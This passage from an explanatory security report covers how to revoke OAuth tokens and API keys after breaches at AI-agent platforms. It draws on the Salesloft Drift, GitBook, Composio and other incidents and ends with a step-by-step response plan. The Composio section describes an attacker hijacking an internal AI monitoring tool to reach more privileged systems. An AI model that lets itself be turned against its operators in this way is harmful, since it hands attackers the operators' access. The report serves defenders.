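3. The server invalidates the token. If it is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, provided it supports that. It may delete the grant too.
4. The server replies with status 200, even if the token was already invalid. If the reply is a 503 error, the client must assume that the token still works and can try again later.

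The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, because services check access tokens in two ways. Some tokens refer to a record at the authorization server. The service looks up that record on every call, so the next call fails after the authorization server cancels it. Other tokens are self-contained, so the service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server.

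Suppose a thief copies Maria's refresh token and a self-contained access token valid from 10:00 to 11:00. If Maria revokes the refresh token at 10:05, the thief can't get new access tokens, but the copied one still passes every check until 11:00. Microsoft 365 has this limitation. Its access tokens last an hour by default, and nobody can revoke them, according to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

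Tool servers add a complication because the double login creates two grants. If Maria removes a tool server from her agent application, the client may lose access to the tool server, but the tool server still has its own grant at the code host. Composio (2026), whose platform connects agents to outside services, similarly warns customers that deleting a connection on the platform doesn't guarantee that the token stops working at the provider. Customers should therefore use a separate function that asks the provider to revoke the token.

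### Changing the password may not help

Changing a password, which people often do after a breach, may not revoke an OAuth grant. According to Microsoft's documentation, if a user logged in to a public client, such as a desktop application, with a password, changing that password revokes the client's refresh token, but a confidential client, which has its own secret, keeps its token. Remote tool servers are usually confidential clients, so the tokens on a breached hosting platform are likely to remain valid after a password change.

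Whether changing a Google password revokes an application's token depends on the token's scope. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password revokes tokens for certain products, including tokens that let an application read mail. A grant for the calendar alone stays valid, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a help page from Nylas, a company that connects applications to mail and calendars. If Maria has one agent for mail and another for her calendar, a new password would cut off only the mail agent.

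### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including the sales database Salesforce. In August 2025 an attacker used those tokens to take data from many customers at once.

The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant, the security company that investigated for Salesloft, found that the attacker also stole secrets stored in environment variables. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) systems and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub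 account, and Mandiant's published summary doesn't explain it either.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, that the attacker exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then downloaded records, with one query requesting up to 10,000 cases. Afterwards the attacker searched the data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's researchers concluded that collecting such credentials was the main aim.

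Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Some of them may have lost nothing. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025). That count leaves out any affected companies that had not come forward.

The response took several weeks. The dates below come mainly from Google, Clari/Salesloft and Salesforce's *Security Advisories*. Workday, a Drift customer, published the steps it took, and SecurityWeek reported when Salesloft's main connection returned.

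| Date (2025) | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the Drift application |
| 23 August | Workday | Learned of the problem, disconnected Drift, invalidated its tokens and began checking which suppliers used it |
| 27 August | Salesforce | Disabled the connection between Drift and Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google | Announced that the attacker also had tokens for Drift Email, revoked them and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
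| 28 August | Salesforce | Disabled all other Salesloft integrations as a precaution |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce and Salesloft | Restored the connection to Salesloft's main product |
| 16 September | Salesloft | Brought Drift back online, with some integrations still off |

Salesloft's first notice told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. The attacker had used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. A customer who relied on Salesloft's first notice would have left those tokens in place. Google announced on 28 August that it had revoked them, 19 days after the attacker used them and eight days after the Salesforce tokens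 stopped working.

The first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce straight away. Anyone who did so gave Drift a new token before the investigation had established that Drift was safe. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. None of the companies reported that the attacker stole these newer tokens.

### Why three parties had to act

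Salesloft operated the integration, so it could revoke Drift's OAuth tokens for all its customers and repair the systems the attacker had entered. It also replaced the secrets that identified Drift to other services, and says this invalidated all the affected tokens.

The upstream services could revoke Drift's access without waiting for Salesloft to finish examining its systems. They also had records that Salesloft's customers needed. The attacker had deleted the query jobs from Salesforce, but the logs survived, and Google advised customers to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attacker had run.

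Customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to cancel the key at that service, because Salesloft couldn't do it for them. Customers also had to find any passwords and keys in the stolen records, because revoking Drift's tokens didn't cancel those.

### GitBook cancels every API token

GitBook hosts technical documentation for software companies. It also stores credentials for customers' other services (Cornelißen, 2026, *GitBook-Angriff mit KI-Agenten*). Its Git Sync feature keeps documentation up to date with a customer's GitHub or GitLab repository. GitBook also runs a tool server that lets coding agents query the documentation.

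According to *Security incident* (GitBook, 2026), an attacker using AI agents gained access to some of GitBook's infrastructure credentials at 19:00 on 2 November 2026. GitBook says it detected the attack immediately. It took offline its application and the documentation sites that require a login, replaced all its infrastructure credentials and invalidated every customer's API tokens. The attacker may have read integration tokens, Git Sync secrets, API tokens and visitors' questions to GitBook's AI assistant.

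Customers then had up to four things to do:

- create new GitBook API tokens to replace the cancelled ones;
- replace any tokens or secrets that connected other tools to GitBook;
- replace the secrets in any integrations they had published;
- log in again to GitBook's tool server if they used it.

Like Mittwald, GitBook could cancel only the tokens it had issued, so customers had to replace secrets for outside services themselves.

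In its first public notice, at 13:15 on 3 November, GitBook told customers they didn't need to do anything yet. It gave them a list of tasks about three hours later. The company wanted to finish restoring its services before giving instructions, but an early warning that outside secrets might be at risk would have been more useful, because customers could have started replacing them sooner.

### What to do first

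Suppose a company's support agent runs on a hosting platform and connects to five services. At 14:00 on a Monday, the platform announces that an intruder has been reading customers' credentials since Friday.

| Service | Credential on the platform | How the company cancels it | When a stolen copy stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Refresh token and self-contained one-hour access tokens | Deletes the grant | Within an hour |
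| Code host | OAuth tokens that the service looks up on each call | Deletes the grant | Almost immediately |
| Customer database | OAuth tokens that the service looks up on each call | Deletes the grant | Almost immediately |
| Cloud storage | Static key that only the agent uses | Deletes the key | Almost immediately |
| Web search | Static key that the company's website also uses | Gives the website a new key, then deletes the old one | When the company deletes the old key |

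The administrator could respond in this order:

1. **14:00: stop the integration.** The administrator switches off the agent and its scheduled jobs. Otherwise, the platform keeps obtaining new tokens that the intruder can copy. Tokens that the intruder already has still work, so this is only a start.
2. **14:05: preserve the logs.** The administrator saves a list of the grants and keys, with their permissions, and starts exporting each service's logs. A service may remove a grant's details when someone deletes it. The exports can continue during the next steps, because waiting for them would give the intruder more time.
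3. **14:10: revoke the grants at the upstream services.** The mailbox comes first because it may receive password resets and login links for other accounts. The intruder could obtain one last mailbox token just before 14:10 and use it until almost 15:10.
4. **14:20: replace the static keys.** The administrator deletes the cloud storage key immediately, since the only program that used it is already off. The search key takes longer because the website needs a replacement first. This is why the grants come before the keys: deleting a grant takes a minute and breaks nothing else.
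5. **14:45: remove accounts and keys that the intruder created.** These could include a guest user at the code host, a new storage key or a rule that forwards mail. They work independently of the agent's credentials, so revoking those leaves them in place. If the administrator removed them before step 3, the intruder could simply create more. The mailbox needs a second check after 15:10, when the last stolen token has expired.
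6. **From 15:15: search the stolen data for secrets.** The agent could read support tickets, and customers may have pasted passwords into them. The administrator searches for words such as "password" and "secret", and for "AKIA", which marks a long-term AWS key. The company cancels its own secrets and warns customers about theirs.
7. **Later: reconnect with narrower scopes.** The company waits until the platform has closed the way in, so that the intruder can't steal the new credentials too. If the agent only answers questions, it gets read access to the code host. It also gets its own search key, so the next replacement won't affect the website.

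The order should change if the logs show a more urgent danger. If the intruder is deleting files from cloud storage at 14:02, the storage key has to be revoked first. With enough staff, someone could also start step 6 as soon as the grants are revoked, because an intruder like the one at Drift may already be testing the passwords.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) supports one part of this order, disconnecting before the extent of a breach is known. On 2 November 2026, the AI provider Fireworks told Notion, which makes workplace software, that attackers had accessed a small set of data. Notion found only artificial test data in it but still disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning. On 6 November, Fireworks said the attackers might also have accessed customer data. The stolen data turned out to include chat transcripts, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords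 or keys they had pasted into chats.

Mailbox access is revoked before the other grants because of an attack on Composio in May 2026. The attacker stole some employees' Gmail tokens, read the login links that other company systems sent by email, and used those links to enter the systems without a password.

In November 2026, intruders may have copied environment variables belonging to customers of the web host Acquia. In *Customer and Partner actions* (2026), the company told customers to delete the old credentials permanently instead of disabling them, presumably because someone could turn a disabled credential back on. It also told them to check every provider's access logs from 09:59 UTC on 19 November, so they didn't have to guess how far back to look.

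### How long do leaked secrets stay valid?

GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the working secrets from 2022 still worked in January 2026 gives a rough half-life, the time it takes for half of the leaked secrets to stop working. If owners cancel them at a constant yearly rate *k*, the share that still works after *t* years is

e^(−*kt*) = 0.64, so *k* = 0.446/*t*.

GitGuardian's second test came three to four years after its first, depending on when in 2022 it found each secret. The rate, *k*, is therefore between 0.11 and 0.15 a year, and the half-life, 0.693/*k*, is between 4.7 and 6.2 years.

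A constant rate is probably unrealistic, because attentive owners may cancel a key within days while others never learn that it leaked. The estimate applies to secrets that GitGuardian found in public, whereas a company that receives a breach notice has a much stronger reason to act.

Even companies that know about a security problem can fail to replace the keys it may have exposed. *Incident Report* (Narayanan, 2026) describes how Chatwoot, which makes customer-support software, fixed a flaw in the software behind its blog but didn't replace credentials that might already have leaked. An attacker with an API key put spam links into published posts. The blog was compromised from May until 1 September 2026, when Chatwoot noticed and revoked the key. No customer data was involved, but a key to a more important system could have worked for just as long.

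The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that in October 2026, attackers stole GitHub tokens using a leaked, unrevoked master key for the gateway software LiteLLM. They then published a malicious Python package that stole more credentials and installed a backdoor.

### No list of what to revoke

A company can revoke only the grants it knows about. If 200 employees have each connected an agent to five services, the resulting 1,000 grants may appear only on each employee's settings pages. The platform has a central list, but that list may be unavailable after a breach. Google and Salesloft both told customers to look up their connections in Drift's settings, but customers could no longer open that page once Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

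A company should therefore keep its own inventory that lists, for each connection, the service, the account, the permissions, where to revoke the credential, and anything else that uses the same credential. The inventory doesn't need to include the secrets, so it can be stored outside the vault without becoming as valuable a target as the vault.

### Keys that other work depends on

Composio had to choose between leaving possibly stolen keys active and revoking them, which would break its customers' products. The attacker had taken control of an internal AI tool that monitored the company's systems, then used it to reach an automated repair system with more access, and finally ran code in the environment that executes customers' tool calls. The attack resembles the confused deputy problem because the attacker used the authority of Composio's own software.

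On Saturday, 23 May, Composio warned that some of its API keys might have leaked. It told customers to replace them by 11 p.m. that day and then began deleting every key created before 11 p.m. on 22 May. It revoked 5,241 keys without waiting for the deadline because they were in a cache the attacker had probably reached, and it acknowledged that this might have caused downtime for customers.

The company also restricted each customer's existing keys to internet addresses that customer had used in the two weeks before the attack. This made a stolen key much harder to use from elsewhere, but it also blocked customers whose addresses had changed, even though their keys were still valid.

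A grace period, during which the old key still works, makes sense if the key may have leaked, but it is harder to justify if an intruder almost certainly has it. Customers can more easily decide whether to revoke a key immediately if they use a separate key for each program. If a company's agent and website share a key, revoking it after a compromise at the agent's platform can take down the website. Upstream services can help by allowing two valid keys at once, so customers can test the new one before deleting the old one.

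### Revoking thousands of grants

The standard revocation request cancels one token at a time, and only the client that received the token can make the request. A platform with 2,000 stored tokens might need 2,000 successful requests, and each service may limit how quickly it accepts them. To make these requests, the platform also needs working copies of the tokens and client secrets.

Composio's breach shows how difficult revocation can be. The company identified 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and a few dozen others, together about 0.3% of its active connections, which suggests a total of roughly 1.7 million. As a precaution, it went far beyond the known leaks and revoked the tokens it could across about 100 services.

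Composio says the connections it can't revoke make up less than 5% of the total, which could still be tens of thousands. Google, for example, refuses a revocation request if a company's administrator approved the application for the whole organization, so the administrator has to remove the application. Google also refuses if the application's OAuth client no longer exists, even though the tokens may still work. An operator should therefore revoke the tokens before deleting the client. Composio also couldn't cancel most customers' API keys for outside services, because few of those services let a platform revoke a key.

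*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard published in February, proposes a single request that revokes all of one user's tokens at an authorization server. The server must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user log in again, but revoking access tokens is optional. A success reply means only that the process has begun. The request would work well when an employee leaves or someone takes over an account.

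Revoking all of a user's tokens works less well for a compromised integration. If a thief stole one platform's tokens for 500 employees, the company would have to send 500 requests to each service, and every employee would lose access through all their other applications too. The company needs to cancel every user's tokens for one client. Salesforce and Salesloft did this for Drift, but neither the revocation standard nor Parecki's draft gives a customer a way to request it. Composio had to ask more than 50 providers to find and revoke the exposed credentials.
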